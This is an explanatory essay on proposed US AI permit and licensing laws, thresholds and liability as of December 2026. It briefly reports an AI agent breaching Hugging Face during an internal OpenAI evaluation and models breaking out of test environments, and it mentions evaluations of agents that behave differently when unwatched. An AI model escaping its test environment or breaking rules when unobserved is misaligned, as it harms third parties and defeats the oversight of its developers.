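# Permits for AI systems: what a permit law must specify and how it would change liability

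## What is an AI permit program, and how does it differ from liability?

A permit is government approval that a person or company needs before an activity is lawful. An official reviews the application and grants or refuses it, and a permit usually comes with conditions that the holder must keep meeting. Factories need permits to emit certain pollutants, and drug makers need approval to sell a new medicine. Under an AI permit program, a company could not train, release or operate certain AI systems until an agency approved. Much of the writing on AI calls such a permit a license.

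Liability is the older and more general way American law deals with dangerous conduct and products. It requires no prior approval. Someone who is harmed sues, and a court decides whether the defendant must pay. Permits become relevant to a lawsuit when the defendant holds one, has broken its conditions, or never applied for one the law required.

As of early December 2026, the United States has no general permit statute for AI, though the idea has circulated for several years. OpenAI once openly advocated licensing for powerful models, according to CSIS's *Toward a Federal Framework*. Legislators then settled on a milder measure, the published safety framework, in which a developer explains how it tests for and limits severe risks. Licensing returned to Congress in the first days of December with the MONITOR Act, which *The strongest AI bills yet* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026) describes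 as a full licensing regime for advanced models.

### Permits and neighboring tools

Air pollution law offers a simple example of a permit that already affects the AI industry. An AI data center in Memphis ran dozens of gas turbines for months without air permits, according to Rep. Nanette Barragán, whose remarks appear in Saxena (2026), *Rep. Barragán Wants the EPA to Publish Annual Data*. Where the law requires such a permit, running the turbines without one is itself a violation, and nobody has to show that the exhaust made a particular neighbor ill.

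The industry also deals with permits in the form of export licenses, which the Commerce Department issues for advanced chips. A permit makes an activity lawful for a named party but does not oblige anyone to go ahead. *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026) reports that licensing records that a House committee chairman released in November 2026 covered nearly 880,000 Nvidia and AMD chips for Chinese buyers, including 150,000 for Tencent. None of those chips had shipped as of May.

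Registration is weaker than a permit. A company tells the government that it exists and what it does, then proceeds without waiting for an answer. American food factories register with the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) this way, and registration does not mean the FDA has approved the food. But since 2011 the FDA has been able to suspend a factory's registration when its food poses a serious danger. A suspended factory may not ship food, so suspension comes close to revoking a permit. For AI, legal scholar Gillian Hadfield's *Legal Infrastructure for Transformative AI Governance* (2026) treats registration regimes for frontier models (the most capable general-purpose models) as infrastructure that a government needs to make and apply rules at all.

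A disclosure duty requires a company to publish or report information but, again, not to ask for permission. The leading example is California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, in effect since January 2026, which requires large developers to publish safety frameworks and report critical incidents (Tam, *United States: Emerging Frontier AI Safety Requirements*). The company still chooses what its framework contains. Rep. Sara Jacobs objected to this in a release from her office, *Jacobs, Maloy, Beyer Release Outline For Sweeping, Bipartisan AI Safety Legislation* (2026), saying that "the companies write their own rules" while their models break out of test environments.

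In an audit, an outsider checks whether a company does what it promised or what the law requires. Illinois will require annual independent compliance audits from 2028, according to Tam. *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer* (Saxena, 2026) reports that the original version of the FRONTIER Act, a House bill from July 2026, would have had independent verification organizations, which are private bodies approved by the government, review developers of frontier models. A company with a bad audit may continue operating unless another rule makes a good audit a precondition, in which case the audit becomes evidence for a permit.

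A certificate is a finding, often by a private body, that a company or system meets a standard. It is usually optional. For example, an AI company can hire an accredited certifier to check its management processes against ISO/IEC 42001, an international standard published in 2023. It may show the certificate to customers, but a competitor may sell the same product without one. Certificates gain legal force when a statute attaches a benefit to them, such as some protection in court.

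A permit program prohibits an activity unless the applicant meets certain conditions, while a ban allows no approval at all. Senator Bernie Sanders has proposed legislation that would permanently ban superintelligence, meaning AI that exceeds human-level intelligence, according to AP's *Beyond Nvidia, Democrats set their sights on preventing AI's worst harms* (2026). Under such a law, a developer could not get approval even by showing that its system was safe. The harder a permit program's conditions are to meet, the closer it comes to a ban.

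Some proposals are borderline cases of a permit program. The American AI Security Act, which Reps. Josh Gottheimer and Mike Lawler introduced on November 10, 2026, would have the National Security Agency review certain models before release. MeriTalk's *Gottheimer Pushes Mandatory AI Reviews, CISA Resources* reports that the agency would have 30 days, extendable by another 30, and that release would then generally depend on carrying out its recommendations. If the agency missed its deadline, the developer could release the model anyway. In an ordinary permit program, the activity stays unlawful until the agency approves it, so delay hurts the applicant. Under this bill, delay would weaken the review instead.

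The Trump administration's practice is harder to classify. President Trump's executive order of June 2, 2026 set up voluntary government access to frontier models and, according to MeriTalk, stated that it did not authorize mandatory licensing, preclearance or permitting. By October, *The Many Open Questions About the Trump Administration's New De Facto AI Model Licensing System* (Conner, 2026) was discussing a framework that the administration had not made public, which left outsiders unsure which models it covered. A company may feel as bound by an informal review as by a statutory one, but if no law required the approval, a plaintiff cannot argue in court that the company broke the law by releasing a model without it.

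According to *The AI regulator's toolbox*, a survey of governance measures, licensing might also make regulators overconfident and let firms use their licensed status to sell harmful products that the license doesn't cover, as has happened in financial services. Registration and disclosure carry less of this risk. Officials can reduce it by stating exactly which product and use they have approved, but some risk remains because customers rarely read the terms.

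### Higgins's permit framework

The fullest legal treatment of AI permits under that name is *Legal Elements of an AI Regulatory Permit Program* (Higgins 2022), a chapter in *The Oxford Handbook of AI Governance* written by Brian Wm. Higgins, a practicing lawyer at the firm Blank Rome. It sets out the legal elements of a national program, modeled partly on existing US permit and approval schemes, in which government administrators control access to the market. An AI system may operate in commerce only if it meets specific technical and other standards and its owner demonstrates an ability to run it within acceptable levels of risk. The owner must also comply with terms and conditions written for that permit, and the program includes mechanisms to enforce these requirements.

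A permit authority therefore reviews both the system and the organization running it. An organization might fail even if its model passes every technical test, because it lacks staff to monitor the model or a plan for shutting it down. The authority also sets conditions for each applicant individually. For example, two hospitals might want to use the same diagnostic software, one with a radiologist checking each result and the other in a remote clinic with no specialist on site. The authority could let the first hospital use the software freely and limit the second to cases where a doctor elsewhere confirms the finding.

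Higgins contrasts this with general approval, in which a regulator clears a type of product and the maker may then sell it widely. His examples are an approach proposed for AI-based medical devices and the European Commission's proposed framework for AI, which later became the EU AI Act. Under the Commission's proposal, a provider of a high-risk system would show that it met the law's requirements, often through the provider's own assessment, and then place it on the market across the Union. General approval is cheaper for everyone because one review serves every buyer and the regulator does not need to know who the buyers are. But it gives the regulator less control over any particular use, which for a general-purpose model may be where most of the risk arises.

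Higgins finds that enforcement in particular could greatly affect how much each approach reduces risk. A likely reason is that when each operator needs its own permit to run a system, officials can suspend one operator without recalling the product from everyone else, and operators know this. If officials neither check a permit condition nor penalize breaches of it, the condition adds paperwork but in practice achieves little more than a disclosure requirement.

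Current proposals do not fit neatly on either side of this distinction. According to Hashim and colleagues, the MONITOR Act would require approval before a model is released. Approval would therefore apply to the model, as with a new drug, rather than to each business that later builds on it. Whether such a program would work like Higgins's permit would depend on how many individual conditions apply to the model after release.

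### What tort law already does

A company that releases an AI system without a permit still faces legal risk under tort law, which applies by default and lets people injured by civil wrongs claim compensation. In the United States, tort law is mostly state law that judges have built up case by case, so details vary.

The most common claim is negligence, or failure to take reasonable care. The plaintiff must prove that the defendant owed a duty of care, that it fell short of that duty, that the failure caused the harm, and that the harm is of a kind the law compensates. Judge Learned Hand gave a well-known formula for reasonable care in *United States v. Carroll Towing* (1947). A defendant is careless if it omits a precaution whose burden B is less than the probability of harm P multiplied by the size of the loss L (B < P × L). If better isolation of a test environment costs $200,000 and would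 remove a 1 percent chance of a $50 million break-in, the expected loss is $500,000, and a company that skips the precaution is negligent under this formula. Courts rarely do the arithmetic, and with a new technology there may be no reliable estimate of P.

OpenAI disclosed that in July 2026 an autonomous agent built on its models breached Hugging Face, a platform for sharing open-source AI, during an internal evaluation that prompted models to attempt advanced exploitation. Broadband Breakfast's *Rep. Ted Lieu Carries an AI Kill Switch Bill Into House Democratic Leadership* (2026) reports that OpenAI had not released the model involved. A negligence suit over such an event would depend on whether a careful laboratory would have sealed off the test. The model acting on its own would not by itself excuse the company, since the claim concerns how the company built and ran the test.

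Under strict liability, a defendant pays for the harm its activity causes even if it did everything a reasonable company would have done. American courts apply this standard mainly to abnormally dangerous activities, such as blasting, and to some defective products. Scholars disagree about whether developing frontier AI counts as abnormally dangerous.

Product liability law covers harm from defective products. A product may be defective because one unit departs from its intended design, because the design is unreasonably dangerous when a safer alternative was available, or because the seller failed to warn of a foreseeable risk. In AI cases, courts must first decide whether software is a product at all, rather than a service or speech. In *Garcia v. Character Technologies* (2025), a suit over a teenager's death, a federal judge in Florida allowed product claims to proceed insofar as they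 concerned defects in a chatbot app rather than the ideas it expressed. The EU's revised Product Liability Directive, which applies to products placed on the market after December 9, 2026, expressly covers software.

Causation is often the weakest part of an AI case. The plaintiff must show that the harm would not have happened without the defendant's conduct, and that it was foreseeable enough for the law to hold the defendant responsible. If a criminal uses a model to write malicious code, the developer will argue that the criminal's choice broke the chain of causation, and that the same code was available elsewhere. Damages can also be an obstacle. Compensatory damages cover losses such as medical costs, lost income and pain, but many states don't allow recovery in negligence for financial loss unless there is also injury or property damage. That rule could defeat a claim by a business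 whose only loss is from a week of interrupted service.

Courts can award punitive damages on top of compensation to punish and deter conduct that was malicious or showed reckless disregard for others. The Supreme Court has limited these awards under the Constitution's due process guarantee, and in *State Farm v. Campbell* (2003) it indicated that few awards above a single-digit multiple of the compensatory damages would survive. The limit matters for AI because a near miss or a small accident may reveal a risk of far greater harm, but a court can punish the small accident only within that range.

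An injured person may sue more than one company, including the developer that trained or substantially modified the model and the deployer that used it or offered it to others. A developer's liability usually depends on its design, testing and warnings, while a deployer's depends on which system it chose, what tasks it assigned, and how it supervised the system. In *Moffatt v. Air Canada* (2024), a Canadian tribunal ordered an airline to compensate a passenger whom its website chatbot had misinformed about fares, rejecting the airline's suggestion that the chatbot was responsible for its own actions. In *Garcia*, the Florida judge let claims continue against Google, which the plaintiff accused of supplying components for the chatbot at issue there. Contracts between developer and deployer can determine which of them ultimately pays, but they do not bind the injured person.

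### Before harm and after harm

In a permit program, officials act before harm occurs. They set the standard, gather evidence from the applicant, and can refuse a permit because of a risk that has never materialized. Liability applies after someone has been harmed. Victims sue, judges and juries set the standard as they apply it, and the money goes to the injured person, whereas fines for breaking a permit condition normally go to the government. A company that expects to be sued still has a reason to prevent harm, so lawyers treat liability as a form of regulation as well as a means of compensation.

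Permit laws and liability both leave gaps. A permit law covers only the activities it lists. A rule that required approval before public release would not have covered the Hugging Face test, since OpenAI had not released the model, but tort law applies to the test regardless. Liability compensates victims only if they know the source of the harm, can prove it, and find a defendant able to pay. A disaster large enough to bankrupt the developer would leave most of its victims without compensation. The argument that governments should use both tools starts from these gaps.

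Public officials, not only victims, can go to court after the fact. According to Wiblin, in *California has a solid plan to stop rogue AI*, California's attorney general is suing OpenAI over the Hugging Face attacks, and no permit is at issue.

### The bills in December 2026

None of the three leading federal bills is law. Senator Adam Schiff, a California Democrat, introduced the MONITOR Act on December 3, 2026, according to his release, carried by Targeted News Service. Jacobs and Don Beyer, both Democrats, and Celeste Maloy, a Republican, published an outline of the SAFE AI Act on November 19 and a discussion draft on December 2. The original FRONTIER Act, H.R. 9925, dates from July 23 and went to the House Energy and Commerce Committee. Its Democratic co-author, Lori Trahan, summarized a revised version on November 19, but Jay Obernolte, the Republican who co-led the original, had not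 formally joined the revised version by December 4. Any bill that has not passed when this Congress ends on January 3, 2027 will lapse, and its sponsors will have to reintroduce it in a Congress where Democrats control both chambers.

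## Which companies, models and activities would need a permit?

A permit law must define what it regulates and which act requires approval. It can regulate AI models, particular uses of AI, or the companies that develop AI. Developers might need approval to buy chips, train a model, release it, or change it after release. These definitions also affect lawsuits, since a developer the law doesn't cover has no permit to cite in its defense.

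Most of the bills with detailed tests for what they cover would impose lighter duties than a permit, such as undergoing audits or keeping the ability to shut a system down. A permit law would need similar tests and would probably borrow them.

### Models, uses and companies

Under model-based regulation, coverage depends on a property of the model, most commonly its training compute, which is the number of arithmetic operations that the developer's chips perform during training. Several bills set the threshold at 10^26 operations. Compute is only a rough proxy for what a model can do, but a developer can estimate it before training starts, so it suits a permit required before training.

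A law could instead name the capability that worries legislators. The superintelligence ban that Senator Sanders and Rep. Greg Casar plan to introduce would cover systems that "match or exceed human cognitive performance and capabilities", and those capable enough to dominate humans, according to WLRN's *With doomsday AI scenarios floated, what regulations are lawmakers pushing?* (2026). But a developer usually can't measure a capability until the model exists, and experts would disagree about what counts as matching a human.

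In 2024, the Center for AI Policy, a Washington advocacy group, proposed a model bill that sorts AI systems into four tiers, of low, medium, high and extremely high concern, and requires permits only for the upper tiers. Most software would need no approval, and regulators could concentrate on a few systems. But someone would have to classify each system, and the decision would matter a lot to a developer whose system is near a boundary.

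Use-based regulation depends on what someone does with AI, such as screening job applicants or diagnosing patients. The EU AI Act takes this approach for its high-risk systems. A hospital might need approval to diagnose patients with a model that its office staff could freely use to draft letters. This approach works well when the danger comes from a recognizable activity, but badly for a model that could help someone build a weapon, because that person would not apply for a permit.

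Company-based regulation, which lawyers often call entity-based, applies to the developer as an organization. An ambitious example is Rep. Pramila Jayapal's National AI Charter Act, a framework she released in October 2026 but has not yet introduced as a bill. It borrows from the federal oversight of national banks. Broadband Breakfast's *Rep. Pramila Jayapal Pitches Bank-Style Federal Charters for AI Companies* (2026) reports that an AI company worth $1 billion or more would need Congress to approve its charter. A new National AI Charter Authority would approve charters for smaller companies, and every charter would need reapproval after 10 years.

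A charter holder could own AI infrastructure or AI systems but not both, and it could not run a search engine or a social network. Its board would need a union representative, a public-interest advocate and a technical safety specialist. High-risk systems would need separate federal approval before release, so a large developer would need both a charter and approval for its riskiest products.

Lina Khan, a former chair of the Federal Trade Commission, endorsed the framework by comparing AI companies with banks, drug makers and nuclear operators. A bank needs a charter for the whole company, while a drug maker needs approval for each new drug. The framework combines the two approaches without defining "AI company", and a broad definition could cover thousands of businesses that only build software on someone else's model.

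### Which act requires approval

*Licensing Frontier AI Development* (Smith, 2024) identifies three stages of development that a government could license: setting up the hardware, training the model and deploying it. In Smith's example, Microsoft would need a license for the data centers where training takes place, and OpenAI would need one license to train a model in an approved center and another to offer the finished model to customers. Alternatively, a single license could cover all three stages, or the government could license only deployment but refuse a license to a developer that had trained its model carelessly.

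That last option is simpler, but Smith warns that a rule aimed only at deployment may miss dangers that arise during training. A foreign government could steal a model from a poorly secured data center before the developer applies for a license. The risk of being refused a license would give the developer a reason to take care, but a refusal after the theft would not get the model back.

**Hardware.** A bill before the U.S. Congress in 2024 would have set up an AI Safety Review Office to oversee advanced chips and cloud computing as well as frontier models. Chips are physical goods made by few companies, so officials can track them more easily than software, but officials can learn little from them about the model that someone will train on them.

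**Training.** California's SB 1047, the *Safe and Secure Innovation for Frontier Artificial Intelligence Models Act*, would have imposed duties on developers before they began training a covered model, including being able to shut it down completely. Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed it in 2024. CSIS notes that SB 1047 placed obligations on developers, compute providers and auditors, while California's later SB 53 and New York's RAISE Act regulate only developers. An official who must decide on a permit before training can review a plan but has no model to test, so the decision depends heavily on the applicant's record and security.

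**Internal use.** A company may use a model for its own research for months before customers see it. The SAFE AI Act would require testing before both internal and external deployment, according to Hashim and colleagues. The AI Kill Switch Act, a House bill from Reps. Ted Lieu and Nathaniel Moran, covers only systems that an operator offers to others. Lieu and Moran introduced it two days after OpenAI disclosed the Hugging Face breach. The bill also excludes incidents in structured testing, as Broadband Breakfast points out, so it might not apply to the breach that prompted it.

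**Release and modification.** Release is the usual trigger, and the MONITOR Act would use it. MeriTalk reports that the American AI Security Act would repeat its pre-release review when a developer deploys a substantially modified model. Modification is hard to define because developers change their products constantly. The agency will have a permanent backlog if every update needs approval, but if few do, the model people use may differ considerably from the one officials approved.

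The U.S. House of Representatives' *FRONTIER Act*, as introduced in July 2026, counts a change as substantial if the change significantly alters how a developer deploys the model and warrants a new assessment of catastrophic risk. The bill's examples include adding a feature and letting customers fine-tune the model (train it further for their own purposes). The regulator would have 180 days after enactment to write more precise criteria.

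### The thresholds in current proposals

The Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act, from Senators Josh Hawley and Richard Blumenthal, has the simplest rule for which systems it covers, and the developer's size makes no difference. According to Biometric Update's *Bill before Congress would push federal oversight into frontier AI*, developers would have to submit any system trained with more than 10^26 operations to the Energy Department for testing before release.

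The FRONTIER Act uses the same threshold and varies duties by company size. Any company that trains a general-purpose model with more than 10^26 operations is a frontier developer. It becomes a "large" one if, over the past 36 months, it and its affiliates had more than $50 million in revenue and spent at least $1 billion on AI development. A "very large" developer has more than $5 billion in revenue and at least $10 billion in such spending. *Congress moves at tech pace*, a commentary on the bill, estimates that roughly five companies would qualify.

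These tests changed quickly. In June 2026 the same two lead sponsors released a discussion draft, the Great American AI Act, that applied only to frontier developers with gross revenue above $50 million, according to Future of Privacy Forum's *Frontier AI Goes Federal*. It defined large developers as those with at least $500 million in annual revenue, according to Hendrix (2026), *Unpacking the Great American Artificial Intelligence Act of 2026*. The draft would not have covered a laboratory funded by investors rather than revenue, however powerful its models. *Congress moves at tech pace* calls this gap the "Ilya loophole", after Ilya Sutskever, whose company Safe Superintelligence had a valuation of about $32 billion and almost no public presence. Seven weeks after the draft, the FRONTIER Act dropped the revenue floor for its lowest tier.

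The AI Kill Switch Act covers a system only if training it costs more than $100 million in computing at US cloud prices and its operator earned at least $500 million from it in the previous year. Anthropic has circulated a draft bill, known as AEGIS, that builds on a framework it published in June 2026. That framework applies to companies that train very large models and have either annual AI revenue above $500 million or annual AI research spending above $1 billion, according to Baker Botts' *Anthropic Proposes Its Own AI Safety Bill* (2026).

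### Three developers compared

Suppose a research lab has trained a model with 3 × 10^26 operations. It earns $10 million a year, spends $1.2 billion a year on research, and is worth $20 billion. A consumer company has trained no model with more than 5 × 10^25 operations, but it earns $3 billion a year from its model and is worth $60 billion. A small legal-software firm downloads an open-weight model, meaning one whose trained parameters anyone can copy. Its developer used 2 × 10^26 operations to train it, and the firm uses 10^23 more to train it on contract law. The firm earns $5 million a year and is worth $40 million.

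| Proposal | Research lab | Consumer company | Legal-software firm |
|---|---|---|---|
| Risk Evaluation Act | Covered | Not covered | Unclear |
| FRONTIER Act (July) | Covered, lowest tier | Not covered | Unclear, lowest tier at most |
| AI Kill Switch Act | Not covered | Narrowly not covered | Not covered |
| Anthropic's framework | Covered through spending | Depends on "very large" | Not covered |
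| National AI Charter Act | Charter from Congress | Charter from Congress | Charter from the new authority, if it is an "AI company" |

The FRONTIER Act closes the Ilya loophole only in part, as the example of the research lab shows. The lab spends $3.6 billion over three years, far more than the $1 billion threshold, but the large tier also has a revenue requirement, and the lab's $30 million over the same period is too little to meet it. The lab would therefore not have to publish a safety framework, undergo an annual audit or register. It would have to publish a report when it deployed a model, but if it kept its models in-house, it would have to file little more than incident reports. With revenue of $17 million a year, it would move up a tier.

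The AI Kill Switch Act would not cover the consumer company because its training run costs too little. If a chip performs 4 × 10^14 useful operations per second and rents for $2.50 an hour, 5 × 10^25 operations take about 35 million chip-hours and cost $87 million. A run one-fifth larger would cost $104 million, and the bill would apply. Millions of people may use the company's product every day, and their use makes an accident likely, but a test that requires a large training run does not measure that use.

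Whether the legal-software firm is a frontier developer depends on whose operations count. The FRONTIER Act adds the original training run to any later fine-tuning that "the developer applies to a preceding foundation model". Rep. Lori Trahan's *Section-by-Section Summary* (2026) likewise counts the original run and subsequent substantial modifications. On a literal reading, the firm's modified model exceeds 10^26 because its predecessor already did, so the firm would become a frontier developer by adding 0.05 percent of the compute. On a narrower reading, the original run counts only against the company that performed it. The narrower reading seems more sensible, but a court would have to choose between the two, and a permit law would need to specify which applies.

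The Center for AI Policy's tiers could separate these cases by risk as well as size. The research lab would be the most likely of the three to need a permit. The software firm would probably be in a lower tier because it uses its model to draft contracts, but a firm that tuned the same open model to break into computer networks should be in a much higher one.

### The case for regulating companies

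Ball and Ramakrishnan (2025) argue in *Entity-Based Regulation in Frontier AI Governance* that a frontier AI statute should apply to large developers, not to particular models or uses. Under their approach, the statute could cover a company once its total annual spending on AI research or on computing power passed a threshold.

Critics of model-based tests object that developers now combine several models with other software and hardware, and that a system's abilities also depend on how much computing power it uses while running. Training compute reflects neither. In addition, as computing gets cheaper, a fixed compute threshold soon covers models that are no longer at the frontier. Critics of SB 1047 made this objection to its threshold of 10^26 operations, and legislators later added a requirement that a covered model cost at least $100 million to train.

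Ball and Ramakrishnan think use-based rules do not solve the problem either. They cite the EU AI Act and a 2025 Texas bill, HB 1709, as evidence that such rules can burden business even more than model-based ones. The burden falls first on the companies that use AI, but some companies respond by not adopting it, which shrinks the developer's market.

Ball and Ramakrishnan argue for regulating the company because some of the most serious risks arise in the organization itself. An employee might sabotage a system that the company relies on for safety, or a rival might steal an unpublished training method. A review of one model would miss both. Banking and insurance law already regulates companies whose risky products change quickly, and only five to ten American firms build frontier systems, so an agency could get to know each of them. The regulator would also learn how large the risks are,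 which Ball and Ramakrishnan say is arguably its main task for now.

The main objection to a spending test is that dangerous models may not come only from the biggest spenders. If computing and training methods improve, a company spending $50 million could build a model that only the largest companies could have built two years earlier, and the test would not cover it. Watching the leaders is reasonable if officials worry mostly about unprecedented abilities, since those usually appear first in the leaders' models. But a fixed ability, such as giving real help to someone making a biological weapon, remains dangerous when small firms can build models that have it.

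A developer could divide its spending among several companies to stay under a threshold, so a statute has to add their spending together. The FRONTIER Act counts affiliates, but its definition describes only control "through an intermediary", so a court that read it literally might exclude a subsidiary the parent owns directly. Spending tests can also cover the wrong companies, such as a carmaker that spends $1 billion a year on self-driving software but builds no general-purpose model. Ball and Ramakrishnan leave such narrow systems out of their proposal, so their trigger would have to distinguish between kinds of AI spending.

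A company permit would also be less useful evidence in a lawsuit about one product. If a developer with a sound charter releases a badly tested model that causes harm, the charter shows that officials approved the company but not whether they examined the model.

The FRONTIER Act and Anthropic's framework combine the approaches. They identify frontier developers by their models, then use company finances to decide which of those developers bear the heavier duties. This spares small firms, but any company that meets only one of the two tests avoids those duties.

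### Exemptions and open weights

Small companies are the usual candidates for an exemption. Anthropic's earlier *Proposed Frontier Model Transparency Framework* would exclude start-ups through a threshold for revenue or research spending. The FRONTIER Act reaches a similar result through its tiers. It also defines a foundation model as one with broad training data, general output and many possible tasks, so a weather-forecasting model would be exempt even above 10^26 operations. The Act does not treat sharing a model with an outsider as deployment if the main purpose is to develop or evaluate the model. Without this exception, a developer might need approval before it could hire outsiders to test whether the model should be approved.

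Open-weight models are harder to handle with permits. A company that runs its model on its own servers can add safeguards, cut off a customer or withdraw the model. Once it publishes the weights, anyone can download and modify them, and the company can't take them back. A decision to permit the release is therefore nearly irreversible, and officials would need to consider what people could do with the model after removing its safeguards. The FRONTIER Act lists releasing weights as an example of a substantial modification, so a developer that had already offered the model through a website might need a new assessment and report.

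The law must also specify when people who download an open model need a permit. Requiring one from everyone who fine-tunes the model would be unenforceable, but exempting them all would let a company obtain a powerful model and make it more dangerous without review. The law could instead require approval only for changes that add a listed capability, such as finding flaws in software, or for further training above a set amount of compute.

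A foreign developer may publish weights without applying to an American agency. One response is to regulate the user. Rep. Josh Gottheimer's CHINA FIREWALL Act would bar Chinese-developed open-weight models from government devices, according to MeriTalk. Private users could still run them.

### Keeping the tests current

A fixed threshold based on operations can become too strict as computing gets cheaper and, at the same time, too lenient as training methods improve. At the prices in the example above, 10^26 operations cost about $174 million. If the cost per operation halves, they cost $87 million, and more companies can afford to exceed the threshold. Better training methods let developers build equally capable models with fewer operations, so some powerful systems fall below it.

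A test based on training cost adjusts for cheaper chips, since $100 million buys more operations each year, but better training methods still weaken it. The revenue test in the AI Kill Switch Act uses what an operator earned from a system in the previous year, so a new system would not be covered in its first months, when its flaws are least known. If each new version counts as a separate system, a developer that replaces its models every few months might never meet the test. Company value, which Jayapal's framework uses, can change with a single funding round.

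So someone must be able to revise the numbers. Under Hawley and Blumenthal's bill, the Energy Secretary may propose a new definition, but Congress has to approve it by joint resolution. Like an ordinary law, that requires majorities in both chambers and normally the president's signature. Charlie Bullock of the Institute for Law & AI calls the regulator's rulemaking powers under Anthropic's draft "almost nonexistent", according to Zvi Mowshowitz's *Leaked Anthropic Draft AI Regulatory Bill Is Unacceptable and Troubling*. If Bullock is right, the regulator would have little room to update anything.

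The FRONTIER Act would require a new under secretary of commerce to review the thresholds at least every two years. Changes would take effect no sooner than 180 days after publication. The under secretary must consider advances in algorithms and hardware, but may only raise the thresholds. If a better training method made 10^25 operations enough to train a dangerous model, the under secretary could not lower the threshold to cover it, and Congress would have to act. *Congress moves at tech pace* proposes letting the regulator lower the compute threshold but not raise it. A regulator with both powers could correct a threshold set too high or too low, but developers just below it would have to plan for a new rule that might require them to apply for a permit.

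## What would an applicant have to show, and what conditions would a permit carry?

Suppose a developer called Larkspur has finished training a coding agent and wants to sell access to it. Larkspur has earned $9 billion and spent $14 billion on AI over the past three years, which would put it in the FRONTIER Act's top tier. Under a permit law, it would have to file an application, give testers access to the model and persuade an official that the model met a legal standard. The permit's conditions would then apply for as long as Larkspur sold the product.

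The three leading bills would treat Larkspur differently. The MONITOR Act would make it wait for the regulator's approval, which Hashim and colleagues say would in effect write the Trump administration's current practice into law. Under the SAFE AI Act, government evaluators would test the agent first, and the commerce secretary could block its release. The July text of the FRONTIER Act would let Larkspur release the agent once it published a report, while a private verifier kept checking the company's safety practices. Rep. Trahan later summarized a revised version, but Broadband Breakfast noted a week afterward that the new bill text had not followed, so the July text remains the fullest account of the bill's procedure.

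### What goes into the file

Part of an application describes the company and can be reused for every model it makes. This part might resemble the safety framework that the July text from the U.S. House of Representatives would require of large developers. The framework would have to explain how the company sets risk thresholds, tests its models against them, and decides whether to release a model or use it in-house. It would also have to cover how the company secures model weights and responds to incidents. An under secretary of commerce would write minimum requirements within 180 days of enactment.

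Larkspur would also file a disclosure statement every year and, if privately held, name anyone who owned 5 percent or more of it. Without a current statement and a paid fee, it could not lawfully develop, deploy or operate a frontier model. This resembles a permit, but it works as registration because officials would have no stated ground for refusing a complete statement. The penalty for operating without a current statement is $10,000 a day, or about $3.7 million a year, which a company of Larkspur's size could easily afford.

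The rest of the file concerns the model. Under the July text, Larkspur would publish a report by the time it released the model, covering the model's intended uses, any restrictions on it and the results of its catastrophic-risk assessments. A permit authority would also want the underlying test logs and a record of the failures testers found, because an official cannot tell from a summary alone whether a good result came from a safe model or a weak test.

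Because much of this evidence comes from the applicant, the law needs to penalize applicants who mislead officials. The July text forbids a developer from knowingly making an inaccurate statement in its model report, but excuses reasonable statements made in good faith. Rep. Jayapal's charter framework would hold individuals accountable by requiring executives to sign safety and compliance certifications every quarter under penalty of perjury, according to Broadband Breakfast.

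### Who tests the model

Evaluators would want to know what Larkspur's agent can do, whether its safeguards hold, and how it behaves when nobody seems to be watching. They might ask it to break into a copy of a company's network, then try to persuade it if it refuses. They might leave it alone with a task it could finish fastest by breaking a rule. The results depend heavily on the testers' effort, since a tester who allows more attempts or supplies better tools may find abilities that a hurried one misses.

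SAFE would give this work to government evaluators inside the companies, while MONITOR and FRONTIER would rely on independent verification organizations. To get a license under the July FRONTIER text, a verifier would submit a plan describing its benchmarks and methods and how it would keep them current. The under secretary would have to find the plan adequate and the verifier independent of the AI industry. The verifier would lose its license if models it had approved turned out to lack acceptable safeguards, unless it had reported the problem and the developer had failed to fix it.

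How much outside review a developer needs would depend on its size. As the Foundation for American Innovation's *The FRONTIER Act Is Congress's Best* explains, a large developer would hire an auditor only to check that it followed its own framework. A very large developer such as Larkspur would also need a licensed verifier to judge whether its safety practices were good enough.

The verifier would report to Larkspur and the under secretary at the same time, at least every six months. Larkspur would have 14 days to describe its response to any recommended corrections, and the verifier would then have seven days to give an opinion on that response. The July text penalizes a developer that skips these steps, but it does not itself require the developer to make the corrections. If Larkspur wrote that it planned to do very little, and the verifier called that inadequate, Larkspur would still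 have complied unless the regulations added a duty to act. The text provides for injunctions to enforce compliance with its verification section. *The uncomfortable truth behind AI debate*, a Washington Examiner opinion piece, describes a broader power, under which an attorney general could ask a court to block a product that a verifier finds too dangerous. For an imminent catastrophe, the verifier would instead refer the matter to the commerce secretary, who can suspend the model.

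Larkspur would also choose and pay its own verifier, which gives the verifier a reason to be lenient. Americans for Responsible Innovation (2026), an advocacy group, proposes that government do most of the testing at first and gradually accredit private verifiers. In the final phase, officials would assign one verifier to each area of risk, so a developer could not choose a lenient one. In *The Path for Federal Frontier AI Governance*, the same group argues that government must do the testing first because no independent private market for this work exists yet.

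The Washington Examiner piece starts from a similar shortage but reaches the opposite conclusion. It favors private verifiers over a better-funded Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), the Commerce Department's AI testing office, "because the tests don't exist yet". Presumably several verifiers trying different methods would find good tests sooner than one agency. But the government can't license verifiers sensibly unless someone there can recognize a good test. *The FRONTIER Act Barely Creates Its Implementing Office*, a commentary on the July text, notes that the bill never mentions CAISI. The new under secretary might therefore have to judge verifiers without help from the specialists the department already employs.

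Under Senator Maria Cantwell's October framework, government and independent experts would test models continuously, and independent auditors would confirm that a developer met federal safeguards before release, according to MeriTalk's *Cantwell Releases Governance Framework for Frontier AI*.

### The legal standard and the burden of proof

The law must specify how good the evidence from tests has to be. Under the July FRONTIER text, verifiers would judge whether a developer's precautions are adequate to ensure that a model's anticipated benefits outweigh its catastrophic risk, given the probability and size of each. The text defines a catastrophic risk as a foreseeable and material risk that a model will contribute to killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people, or to more than $1 billion in property damage, in a single incident. The incident must involve conduct on a list that includes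 help with weapons, autonomous cyberattacks and escape from the developer's control.

Suppose Larkspur's agent would bring $3 billion a year in benefits, and evaluators put the yearly chance of a $500 billion catastrophe at 1 in 1,000. The expected loss is $500 million a year, so the agent passes a cost-benefit test. At a chance of 1 in 100, the expected loss is $5 billion a year, and it fails. The decision therefore depends on an estimate that nobody can make with much confidence. An acceptable-risk standard would ignore benefits. If the law capped the yearly chance of catastrophe at 1 in 10,000, the agent would fail at either estimate.

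A developer could also meet the FRONTIER standard, which weighs benefits against risk, and still be negligent. Suppose a $10 million precaution would halve the 1-in-1,000 risk, reducing the expected loss by $250 million. Larkspur's agent passes without the precaution because its benefits already exceed the risk. But under the Learned Hand formula, skipping it is negligent because the precaution costs less than the expected loss it would prevent.

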